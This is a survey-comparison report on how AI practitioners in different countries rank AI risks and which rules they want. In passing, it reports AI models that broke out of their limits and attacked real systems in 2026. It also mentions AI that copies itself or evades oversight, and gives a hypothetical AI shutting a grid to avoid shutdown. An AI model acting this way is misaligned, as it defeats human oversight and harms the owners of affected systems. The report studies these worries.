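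*L'Intelligence Artificielle à IJCLab* (Bouvet, Allaire and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire at one French laboratory that received 256 responses, 137 of them complete. Only 31 people had a scientific AI project under way, and 52 did not use AI at all. Waag Futurelab's *Digital security biggest concern with increasing use of AI* reports that the Dutch consultancy Berenschot found digital security to be by far the biggest challenge for organisations introducing AI. Those organisations use AI but do not necessarily develop it, so their answers resemble those of the Russian system administrators who worried about information security.

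The London survey reached far more European researchers than any of these polls. Of the 3,765 respondents who named a country, roughly 1,090 (about 29%) live in the EU. Neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Karanam report the EU respondents' answers separately, and the headline findings of the companion report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also describe the whole sample. The team could still use its data to test whether European and American researchers have different worries.

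Another possible source is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their views after seeing the group's answers. It included 76 experts from Europe and 91 from North America. But most of them worked on AI risk professionally, so their answers would be a poor guide to what ordinary developers think.

### Do Europeans worry about privacy and Americans about catastrophe?

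The best direct comparison of views on catastrophe comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues found that researchers educated in Europe, including Britain, gave the same median answer to its direct questions about extinction or disempowerment as those educated in North America. Although both groups had published at the same venues, some difference should have appeared if American researchers took catastrophe much more seriously.

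Worry about personal data isn't confined to Europe either. In the London survey, 65% of researchers chose the use of personal data without consent from a list of AI's possible harms (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 29% of respondents lived in the EU, so even if all of them chose it, the other 36 percentage points must have come from the 71% who lived elsewhere. At least half of the researchers outside the EU (36/71, or about 51%) therefore shared this concern, although the figure doesn't show how many of them were American.

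A researcher can also worry about both privacy and catastrophe. In answer to the London survey's open question, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named privacy as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who didn't. The first group was also more likely to name existential risk or alignment, which suggests that privacy and catastrophe don't worry opposite kinds of people.

There is some evidence that European institutions affect how practitioners approach ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites research in which Germany's tradition of works councils, which represent employees inside companies, helped ethical frameworks become established. Norwegian practitioners stressed fair results and giving users a say in design. But American practitioners have also raised concerns about rights. In a comparison with China cited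 in the same review, they worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality.

The American public doesn't fit the contrast well either. In another study in the review, Americans gave higher priority to privacy, transparency and accountability than AI practitioners did. According to Enerzine, political scientists at the University of Zurich ran experiments with more than 10,000 people, including Americans, and found that participants worried more about AI's present harms than about a future catastrophe.

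The contrast seems to come more from European law, and from the questions researchers ask because of it, than from practitioners' answers. Klymenko and colleagues chose to study Europe partly because data protection rules play a large role there, and they asked only about privacy, so that is what developers discussed. An earlier study of North American companies, which their paper cites, also found that many developers felt poorly equipped to protect privacy.

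Law can also change what developers worry about at work. If a regulator can fine a company for a data leak, an engineer there has reason to mention leaks first, even if she thinks a loss of control would be far worse. One of the 25 developers, who works in India for a European employer, called legal compliance the "highest concern" for companies. In this case, at least, the concern can't come simply from living in Europe.

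## What do AI researchers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia say?

Very few polls have included AI researchers in these regions. The London survey reached 714 people working in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them worked in China or India. The other 45 countries had about 286 respondents, an average of six each. In a country with six respondents, one changed answer would move the national result by 17 percentage points. India is better covered, with roughly 130 respondents if about 300 of the 714 worked in China.

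O'Donovan and colleagues expected marginalised groups of researchers to have different priorities, which gave them a reason to look at these answers separately. They compared women with men and found that women were twice as likely to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%), but they published no such comparison for poorer countries. Treating the 286 respondents from those countries as one group would allow a rough comparison, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at best, but the group might well combine countries as different as Brazil and Bangladesh.

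### Where interviewers have gone

Interviews could make up for some of this, since a researcher with a small budget can learn a lot from twenty conversations. In *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, presented at a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, Brown, Larasati and colleagues checked where such interviews had taken place. They reviewed existing studies, published between 2013 and June 2023, in which AI researchers, developers and other experts talked about the effects of AI in general. Of 386 search results, 27 papers met their criteria.

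| Whose views the papers covered | Papers |
|---|---|
| No detailed breakdown, but mostly technology companies, or projects in North America and Europe | 12 |
| People in North America, Europe, Australia and Taiwan | 11 |
| People from a mix of world regions | 2 |
| People in the Asia-Pacific region | 2 |

They then looked specifically for researchers from under-represented countries and found only four more studies. None came from Central or South America.

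The gap is probably somewhat smaller than this suggests. Brown and colleagues left out studies of AI in a single field, such as health or education, and they suspect that practitioners in poorer countries often work on such specific problems. They also searched only in English, though studies exist in other languages. In Brazil, for instance, researchers surveyed 39 AI professionals in mid-2025 about ethics in their daily work and published the results in Portuguese.

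Brown and colleagues conclude that most practitioners everywhere focus on whether their tools are legal, unbiased and built on good data. Those from poorer countries seemed more aware of how wealth and political power determine what AI does and to whom. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and part of the difference may come from what the interviewers set out to study. One team interviewed 16 people in Senegal and Cambodia to map who shapes AI there, and found that foreign consultants and governments were key actors. Another team interviewed 26 practitioners in Finland and Singapore about the future, and all but one thought AI would eventually be as intelligent as a person. The two groups might have given more similar answers if they had been asked the same questions.

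A study in India used 36 interviews to examine algorithmic fairness. Brown and colleagues, who describe the interviewees as AI researchers, report that Western ideas of fairness, often modelled on American law, fitted local conditions badly and left out moral ideas such as restorative justice, which aims to repair harm. An Indian engineer who worries a great deal about unfair AI could therefore find few of those concerns listed in a questionnaire written around American categories of discrimination.

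Surveys in Africa have mostly asked about topics other than AI risk. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) drew 156 responses from Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. Nearly 58% came from Ghana, and the largest age group was 18 to 24, so the survey mostly covers Ghanaians and young people at universities, not practitioners. Respondents expected AI to shape their field within ten years but seldom got to work with it. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), students scored 1.43 for taking part in AI coursework or research. The survey covered courses, equipment and job prospects, and wasn't designed to measure fear of AI. The obstacles respondents named were money, infrastructure and poor communication.

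*Nteasee* (Asiedu, 2024) comes closer, reporting experts' views on AI for health in African countries. The experts' main themes were trust and mistrust, ethical concerns, and systemic barriers to bringing AI into health care. Asiedu, who works at Google Research, contrasts their answers with those of 672 members of the public in five countries.

A brief search found no poll of attendees of the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African AI researchers, or of people connected with the ILINA Program, which supports African work on AI safety. Masakhane, a network that builds technology for African languages, may have surveyed its own members.

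### Dependence, languages, data and jobs

Without polls, the best evidence comes from focus groups and from what researchers have written together. Four concerns come up often: dependence on foreign companies, missing languages, data extraction, and jobs. Support for each varies from place to place.

*Futuro de la Inteligencia Artificial en Latinoamérica* (2023) ("The future of AI in Latin America"), a chapter of the Latin American AI Index, describes focus groups with experts from eight countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile. Organisers gave each group one subject, such as health or democracy, and asked for optimistic and pessimistic futures. All the groups worried about the growing power of corporations. The automation group imagined companies becoming more powerful than states by controlling the essential means of production.

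*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 25 authors, makes a similar complaint about American and Chinese companies, citing Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. The danger for developers is practical, since a programmer in Kampala who builds a tool for clinics on an American company's model may have to shut it down if the company triples the price.

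This concern also exists in rich countries. A majority of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, most of whom work in rich countries, thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. African governments seem less concerned. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of their AI strategies and public statements, found that the governments paid little attention to dependence on foreign technology and wrote far more about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

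African researchers are especially worried that AI neglects their languages. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* notes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, perform worse in African languages than in English and produce more false statements in them. Segun and colleagues want AI models tested in at least 25 African languages. The Latin American experts, by contrast, counted language among their region's advantages, because much of the continent shares one. They worried that medical systems built on data from northern countries would perform poorly where diseases, climate and living conditions are different.

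Researchers object that there is too little data and that foreigners take too much of it, and both can be true. Interviewees in Senegal said that private companies often held the data local developers needed. If a foreign company collects millions of conversations in Wolof and keeps them, a start-up in Dakar still can't use them. Extraction also covers labour. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day for AI systems, including some that show murder or child abuse, often with little or no counselling.

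The evidence on how much practitioners worry about jobs is fairly weak. Segun and colleagues list labour disruption among Africa's main risks, and the Latin American groups discussed automation because the organisers had made it one of their six subjects. But none of these sources reports how many researchers put jobs first. In the London survey as a whole, only 7% of respondents put jobs first.

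### What experts at the AI4GS meeting chose to study

AI4GS's *AI for the Global South*, published in 2026, sets out a research agenda for the next ten years. More than 40 invited experts drew it up in Abu Dhabi from 11 to 13 December 2025. A university in Abu Dhabi and the local campus of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi organised the meeting, and Microsoft sponsored it. Participants proposed questions within their own fields, refined them in mixed teams, and then chose twelve by vote.

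Each of the four concerns has its own question. One is how poorer countries can build AI that is cheap to run and under their own control, and another is how communities can control their data throughout its use. A third is about access across languages and dialects. According to the report, a single label such as "Hindi" covers very different ways of speaking. On jobs, the experts focused on informal workers, who have no contract or benefits and make up more than two-thirds of the labour force in the countries concerned. The remaining questions cover topics such as education, research networks and how to measure AI's effects quickly enough to be useful.

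No question has loss of control, misuse or extinction in its title, and the text mentions military use and scams as risks only in passing. The task itself is a plausible explanation. The organisers wanted an agenda for increasing AI's *positive impact on the Global South*, and that wording favours problems that are worse in poorer countries. Extinction would be equally bad everywhere, so all 40 experts could fear it and still leave it off the list. Microsoft's sponsorship is an unlikely explanation, since the report strongly criticises reliance on northern technology companies, which Microsoft probably disliked.

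The agenda therefore shows what these particular people want others to study. The organisers invited them, and the meeting was for researchers who work "for and with" communities in the Global South, so some may live in rich countries.

### Young people stress opportunity

Young adults in some of the same countries seem much more optimistic about AI. Stuff, a South African technology magazine, reported on a 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development and academics at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. It covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in eight African countries, India and Nepal, with Britain included for comparison. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning, and half thought it would improve their work and economic prospects within five years. Only 14% already earned money directly from AI tools.

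These respondents are members of the public, and probably well-connected ones. Two-thirds used AI every day, although in every African country except Nigeria more than half said that expensive mobile data limited their access. People who can't afford to get online at all are unlikely to use AI as often or to be as hopeful. The national figures are also rough, because there were fewer than 190 respondents per country on average.

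They had worries as well as hopes, so they differ less from the researchers than they might appear to. Depending on the country, 32% to 50% were concerned about AI's effect on their future income. A student in Zimbabwe complained that AI tools learn from major languages, "unlike Shona", and a Ugandan made a similar complaint about Luganda. The people who used AI most often also worried most, above all about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies are. Specialists in the London survey and in China were calmer than people further from the technology, so using AI heavily may affect people differently from building it. It's also possible that people who already worry about their data notice more when they use AI every day.

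The young people surveyed answered questions mostly about their own lives, where a free tutor on a phone is clearly useful. A researcher thinking about her country's economy could welcome the same tutor but object to a Californian company controlling it.

### Is catastrophic risk a rich-country concern?

Anthony and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that the main AI risks in the Global South today have less to do with northern ideas of AI safety than with long-standing "extraction, exclusion, or marginalization". To show how context differs, they give the example of Tanzania, where the government wanted AI to help decide which roads to repair. Existing systems had been trained on smooth American and European roads, but most Tanzanian roads are partly dirt.

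Several African researchers have similar priorities. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), which introduces a webinar, sets aside "killer robots" and existential threats to ask whose safety is at stake. Segun, who spoke at the webinar, and his co-authors fear that if powerful countries focus on the technical side of safety, they will neglect its social and economic side, which matters more where people have less protection. They cite past cases, such as altered audio clips that inflamed ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 election.

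Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that general concern about AI isn't enough. They mean systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision, which they thought might exist within five to ten years. Such systems, they argue, would make existing weaknesses much worse:

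- Poorer countries compete largely through cheap labour. If AI can do the work of a call centre in Nairobi, the foreign company that hired it has no reason to stay.
- Africa, Asia and the Middle East already have the most armed conflicts, and AI could make them larger, more frequent and more deadly.
- Where institutions are weak, rulers could use AI to make repression last.
- People with high trust in technology would be easier to manipulate.
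- Cultures that already have little influence could lose more of it.

Their sixth reason is misalignment. Developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on good values, and failure could kill a great many people, possibly everyone. They also point to Myanmar as an example of how badly a country can suffer from technology it had no part in designing. Internet use there rose from under 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and platforms designed abroad helped to spread ethnic hatred.

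The two sides disagree less about facts than about whether to focus on present or future risks. Anthony and colleagues write about risks "today", while Abungu and colleagues write about machines that didn't yet exist, so someone could accept both papers in full. The first five reasons describe poverty, war and repression made worse, and don't require a belief in runaway AI. Only the sixth is about extinction, which the anglophone safety community has a reputation for being preoccupied with, and poorer countries have the same reason to worry about it as everyone else.

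Abungu and colleagues want poorer countries to use whatever influence they have on how companies develop AI. Their reason is that if the governments whose companies build AI race each other instead of working to prevent extinction, people in Ghana bear the same risk as people in California with much less say over it. A sceptic could reasonably answer that a ministry with three AI specialists should put them to work on election fraud and leave extinction to those governments, but that works only if those governments act to prevent it.

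The camps also overlap. Abungu co-wrote Segun and colleagues' agenda, which has 25 authors and includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety. Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* summarises a discussion whose participants wanted to look beyond "superintelligence" fears. It also warns that an AI system trained on biological data could help someone design highly toxic agents, a danger that would be familiar to safety researchers in London.

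Neither side has counted how many practitioners agree with it. Abungu was a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so his paper can't show that African researchers reached this worry independently of the anglophone safety community. The opposing case came from a Washington think tank. Asking a few hundred people at the Deep Learning Indaba the AI Impacts question about extinction, and an open question about their main worry, would reveal more about African researchers' beliefs than either paper can.

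## Are cyberattack and war feared more than loss of control outside the English-speaking world?

Official writing gives some support to the idea that China worries about cyberattack while the United States worries about AI escaping human control. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares the risks discussed in documents from the two countries. It found some Chinese concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much wider discussion of this in the United States. The general cybersecurity of AI systems got more attention in China. However, the documents include a presidential order, and people who draft such orders seldom build AI, so the comparison may not reflect what AI practitioners believe.

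Misalignment does not appear to be the main fear of people who work in AI in the English-speaking world. This weakens the broader claim that they fear misalignment while their counterparts elsewhere fear cyberattack and war. Malicious use was the most common main worry in the London survey, and the 2023 AI Impacts respondents were most often concerned about false information. The people who put misalignment first belong mostly to the anglophone safety community, a small part of the field even in Britain and the United States.

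Three more surveys test the claim better because, in each one, the same people answered questions about weapons or cyberattack and about some form of misalignment or loss of control.

### A Delphi study of 272 AI risk experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Experts rated 24 risks in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Repeated rounds can help resolve disagreements that arise only because experts understood a term differently, but they can't correct a bias that the whole panel shares. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues.

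Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new protection against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they take sensible, affordable steps.

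Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With mitigations, both fell to 12%. For AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, mitigations cut the estimate by 8 points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. Of the 24 risks, 18 were at 10% or more under business as usual, and none fell below 5% even with mitigations.

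Weapons and cyberattacks ranked only slightly above misalignment. The 95% interval for weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% for misalignment. The definition of catastrophe may also have raised the figure for cyberattacks, since one that shut down banks for a month might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The team acknowledges that experts may find security disasters easier to picture than slower kinds of harm.

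"Dangerous capabilities" can't be counted solely as a fear of cyberattack and war or as a fear of loss of control, because it covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned AI or a malfunction. If an AI system shut down a power grid because a criminal told it to, the case would belong under weapons and cyberattacks, but if it did so to stop its operators from switching it off, the case could go under misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

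The experts disagreed a good deal about misalignment. Some commented that AI has no goals of its own and can only reflect the values people build into it, while others thought a disaster was unlikely but would happen very fast if it came. An average may not show a split like this. If two-thirds of a panel said 2% and the rest said 47%, the average would be 17%, which is far from anyone's answer.

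The team also asked all 272 experts to choose the risks that concerned them most, up to three from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%, and misalignment was not in the top five. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random. Still, nearly three-quarters of them did not choose that risk, and it received only about 14 more votes than the risks tied for fourth.

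The study has too few respondents from other parts of the world to show whether experts there rank these risks differently. Of the 211 people whose region it gives, 43% came from North America and 36% from Europe. Only 17 came from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Even for the 17 from Asia, a share of about 27% would have a margin of error of 21 percentage points either way.

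The study's panel, made up largely of Western specialists in AI risk, chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, though one might expect such specialists to put misalignment first.

### What American security professionals fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on defence, diplomacy, intelligence and technology policy, most of whom aren't AI practitioners. All were based in the United States, 87% had worked for its government, and half of those had served for ten years or more. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey from April to July 2026. It used a convenience sample, inviting 350 people through its professional networks and offering them $150 each. The project's funder, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists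 broadly agree it can be done safely.

Respondents ranked what they saw as the three greatest threats from AI to American national security. Most (72%) included "adversarial misuse", such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Equal shares (39%) included security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI.

The question encouraged this ranking, because a former Pentagon official asked about threats to national security will naturally think of adversaries. The pollsters also listed the options in a fixed order, which may have favoured those near the top.

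The same respondents also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so respondents disagreed widely, though most thought the chance was substantial. They may also have imagined quite different events, since a program that runs unnoticed on a stolen server for an afternoon and a machine that nobody can ever switch off are both outside human control. Most respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1%, which suggests that many had something less than a permanent takeover in mind. However, 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

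Their military fears also had a lot to do with control. The top concern about AI in the armed forces, which 62% placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, ahead of rivals' AI eroding American superiority. Someone who fears that commanders will have too little time to overrule a machine fears both war and loss of control, so a poll that makes respondents choose between the two will misrepresent that person's views.

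The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons gave similar answers. Faulty AI recommendations made the top three for 62% of them, as did people's tendency to trust a machine when time is short. In their comments, they most feared a nuclear war that nobody intended. For example, an AI system might mistake a satellite launch for a missile, and an officer with a few minutes to decide might believe it.

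Another 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the section on cyberattack. Nine in ten rated AI that finds and exploits software flaws as a high or critical risk, and 57% expected AI to favour attackers over defenders. Twenty-eight percent were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its task in cyberspace, and nobody was highly confident.

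Real events have since made these dangers even harder to separate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents, made public in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. When an AI hacks a company without being told to, that is both a cyberattack and a loss of control. The earliest disclosure they cite came six days after the survey closed, so the answers don't reflect these events.

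These Americans put misuse first, seemingly because of their work. The Russian system administrators who feared AI also worried about information security, although they live in a rival country. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that profession matters. Separating profession from country would require asking security professionals and AI researchers in both countries the same question. If security professionals in both countries chose cyberattack and researchers in both chose something else, profession would be the better explanation. Nobody has published such a poll, but an older survey allows part of the comparison.

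### Researchers who studied in China and in the United States

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The respondents were 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of the 3,030 contacted. Each respondent was given five issues drawn at random from a list of 13, and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

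The published averages include a breakdown by where respondents took their first degree.

| Issue | Studied in China | Studied in the US |
|---|---|---|
| AI cyberattacks | 2.17 | 2.34 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| AI that is safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Surveillance | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Competition between the US and China | 2.26 | 1.90 |

The ratings for cyberattack (first row) are higher for the United States, and those for misalignment (third row) are higher for China. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese researchers worried more about cyberattack and Americans more about misalignment. Only the ratings for autonomous weapons differ in the expected direction, and only slightly.

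The numbers are too small to support the opposite claim, since between 17 and 39 people stand behind each average. For alignment, the gap is 0.34 points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.35,

so the true gap could just about be zero. The larger groups of researchers educated anywhere in Asia (2.51) and anywhere in North America (2.18) differ by 0.33, with a margin of 0.28. That is firmer, but anyone who compares 13 issues can expect an occasional gap of this size by luck. The wording is also broad. A researcher who thought only of reliable software could have rated "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" as very important without ever worrying about a machine with its own aims.

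The clearest difference by education was over surveillance, rather than cyberattack or alignment. Researchers who studied in Europe rated surveillance at 2.81, compared with 2.10 among those who studied in China.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the researchers with 2,000 American adults who had rated the same issues in 2018. The public ranked cyberattacks second and autonomous weapons third, but neither made the researchers' top five. The researchers' top three were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles and the failure of critical systems, rated within 0.02 points of one another. Researchers who had studied in the United States rated cyberattacks 0.25 points lower than the American public did, but differed from researchers who had studied in China by only 0.17 points. On this issue, being an AI researcher seems to have mattered at least as much as where the researcher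 had studied.

The team asked respondents whether researchers should work on three kinds of military technology for the country where the respondent worked. A majority (58%) strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which pick targets and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on software for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Views were broadly similar among respondents who had studied in different places.

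This opposition is different from fear of war. One engineer may refuse to build an autonomous drone because she thinks machines should never decide to kill. Her colleague may fear enemy drones so much that he wants his own country to build them first. He fears military AI at least as much as she does, but only she would count among the 58%.

Researchers did place more trust in the military of the country where they had studied. The team asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, again from 0 to 3. Researchers who had studied in China gave the Chinese military 1.01 and the American military 0.56, while those who had studied in the United States gave them 0.27 and 0.92 respectively. Even the higher scores were low, since 1 means "not too much trust".

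Each of these figures comes from 15 to 24 people. Nearly all the people who rated the two militaries did their research in the United States, so the Chinese graduates among them were mostly emigrants. Researchers who stayed in China might well answer differently.

The American public again differed sharply from researchers. It rated its own military 1.56 on a similar question, while researchers working in the United States rated it 0.73. This difference of 0.83 is more than twice the 0.36 difference between American and Chinese graduates in their ratings of the same military. But the two groups of graduates differed by 0.74 on the Chinese military, so background can matter a great deal when a question names a country.

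### Which polls let people choose loss of control?

The top answer in each country depends partly on which options the poll offered, so comparing top answers across countries does not compare fears alone. The table lists each poll's options.

| Study | Respondents | Question format | Top concern | Could they choose loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | AI risk experts, mostly in North America and Europe | Choose up to three of 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, as AI pursuing its own goals |
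| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Security professionals, United States | Rank three threats to national security | Adversarial misuse | At least as people gradually ceding agency |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conference authors, many countries | Rate five of 13 issues | Bias in criminal justice, narrowly | Only within a broad item on safe and aligned AI |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Conference authors, many countries | Rate concern about scenarios | False information | Yes, as powerful AI with badly set goals |
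| London survey | Authors of AI papers, 92 countries | Open question | Malicious use | Yes, in their own words |
| Zeng and Sun | Mostly people outside AI, China | Open question about strong AI | Losing control | Yes, in their own words |
| Corvino and Li | Students, China | Rank dangers of AI | Surveillance or loss of privacy | Only as part of existential risk |
| Koval and Ushkin | Data specialists, Russia | Interviews about data ethics | Privacy and data leaks | Only if they raised it themselves |
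| Cloud.ru survey | IT specialists, Russia | Choose everyday drawbacks | Dependence on technology | Only over everyday processes |
| Klymenko and colleagues | AI developers, mostly in continental Europe | Rank five privacy threats | Misuse | No |

Loss of control comes first in only one row, a Chinese poll. Weapons, cyberattack or an adversary's misuse come first in the two polls whose respondents were mostly Western or entirely American. This is the reverse of the claim, but it doesn't show that people in China worry more about loss of control and Americans more about cyberattack, because each poll's question favoured the answer it got. Zeng and Sun asked about machines at least as capable as people, while the American pollsters asked about national security.

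The polls from Russia and the poll of European developers didn't offer loss of control of a powerful AI as an answer, so we can't tell from their results how much those respondents fear it.

Neither cyberattack nor war was among the drawbacks in the Cloud.ru results or the dangers that Corvino and Li report, so those polls can't show that Russians or Chinese students fear them most. Only the open questions let people answer however they liked, and even then the subject of the question influenced their answers.

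*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of German and Chinese participants, covered both misuse and more capable machines. Every Chinese participant who rated misuse by criminals gave it the maximum risk score of 100%, while AI that surpasses human intelligence scored 40%. This seems to fit the claim, but unanimous answers are more likely when only a few people rate each item. Some of the German results are also odd. AI that increases social justice received a risk score of 83%, higher than AI that supervises people's private lives.

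The best evidence for the claim comes from Brauner and colleagues' survey of academic experts, mostly in Germany. The experts rated misuse by criminals and AI that determines warfare each about 30 points riskier than AI that people can no longer control, but so few experts rated each scenario that gaps of this size could be due to chance. If the gaps are real, these experts fear crime and war more than loss of control, but it is unknown whether English-speaking experts do too, because nobody has asked them to rate the same scenarios.

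## Which rules do practitioners in different countries want?

A researcher who worries about forged videos and one who worries about losing control of AI might both want the government to test powerful models before anyone can use them. Knowing what practitioners fear therefore doesn't tell us which laws they would support, and only a few pollsters have asked them about laws.

### A pause in development

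On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yi Zeng, who signed it, wanted to know what people in China thought. His Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) and CAIEG, an AI ethics research centre where he also works, put an anonymous questionnaire online, and 566 people had answered it by 4 April. CLAI and CAIEG published the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023).

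| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Supports a six-month pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% |
| Supports a six-month pause in all research on large models | 5.7% |
| Opposes a pause | 30.6% |
| Doesn't believe a pause would work | 29.5% |

About 33% therefore backed some kind of pause, close to the 35% that Corvino and Li later found among students in Beijing. Among people who worked on large models, around 27% supported a pause and 46% opposed one. The published percentages fit a group of 70 people, 32 of whom would have opposed a pause. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this was a convenience sample.

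Respondents who opposed a pause gave very different reasons. Some thought large models did more good than harm, and others thought a real stop was impossible. A few thought the models were overrated and the fears therefore meaningless. Supporters of a pause mentioned misuse, unemployment, loss of control and threats to human existence.

The AAAI survey of 475 people seems to have found much stronger opposition. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. Of the sample, 67% worked mainly in universities, about a fifth were students, and a little over half were in North America (AAAI, 2025).

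Much of the difference could come from the questions. The Chinese poll had a separate answer for people who thought a pause would be useless, and counting them as opponents raises opposition from 31% to 60%. The AAAI question also described a pause with no end date, which could last for decades if nobody found a way to make AI safe. A researcher might accept a six-month pause but reject an open-ended one.

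Practitioners disagree about how fast to develop AGI, even within small groups. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, most of the roughly ten safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while about a third of the 18 industry professionals preferred rapid development. Opinion may have moved since these polls, given that most respondents in the 2026 survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop.

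### Mandatory safety rules

Zeng's team also asked whether "the ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. Overall, 91% said yes. So did 81% of those who worked on large models and 93% of other AI professionals.

Among the people who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause and 81% wanted the framework, so at least 27% must have held both views. In the whole sample, 83% of those who opposed a pause supported the framework.

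An engineer might oppose a pause but support mandatory safety tests for practical reasons. Suppose an engineer named Wang trains language models in Hangzhou. She thinks that a six-month pause would cost her company money, that foreign rivals would ignore it, and that everyone would then carry on as before. But she would welcome a rule that no hospital may use a language model until it has passed a safety test, because the rule would bind her competitors too and she could keep working during testing.

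Wang's colleague might also say yes while imagining something much weaker, such as a checklist that each company fills in. The question doesn't specify who would write the framework, what a model would have to pass, or whether anyone could block its release. CLAI and CAIEG conclude that most practitioners see such a framework as the way to solve the problem. The answers show only that respondents accept the principle of binding rules, and few people would want to tell a pollster that they oppose ethics and safety.

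The framework would also apply to models in use, whereas the open letter was about training. If a company trained a very capable system but kept it in the lab, a rule about social services might never apply to it. Someone worried that an AI could escape human control before its release would need a different rule.

American experts were more evenly divided when asked a more balanced question. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. It drew them from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough.

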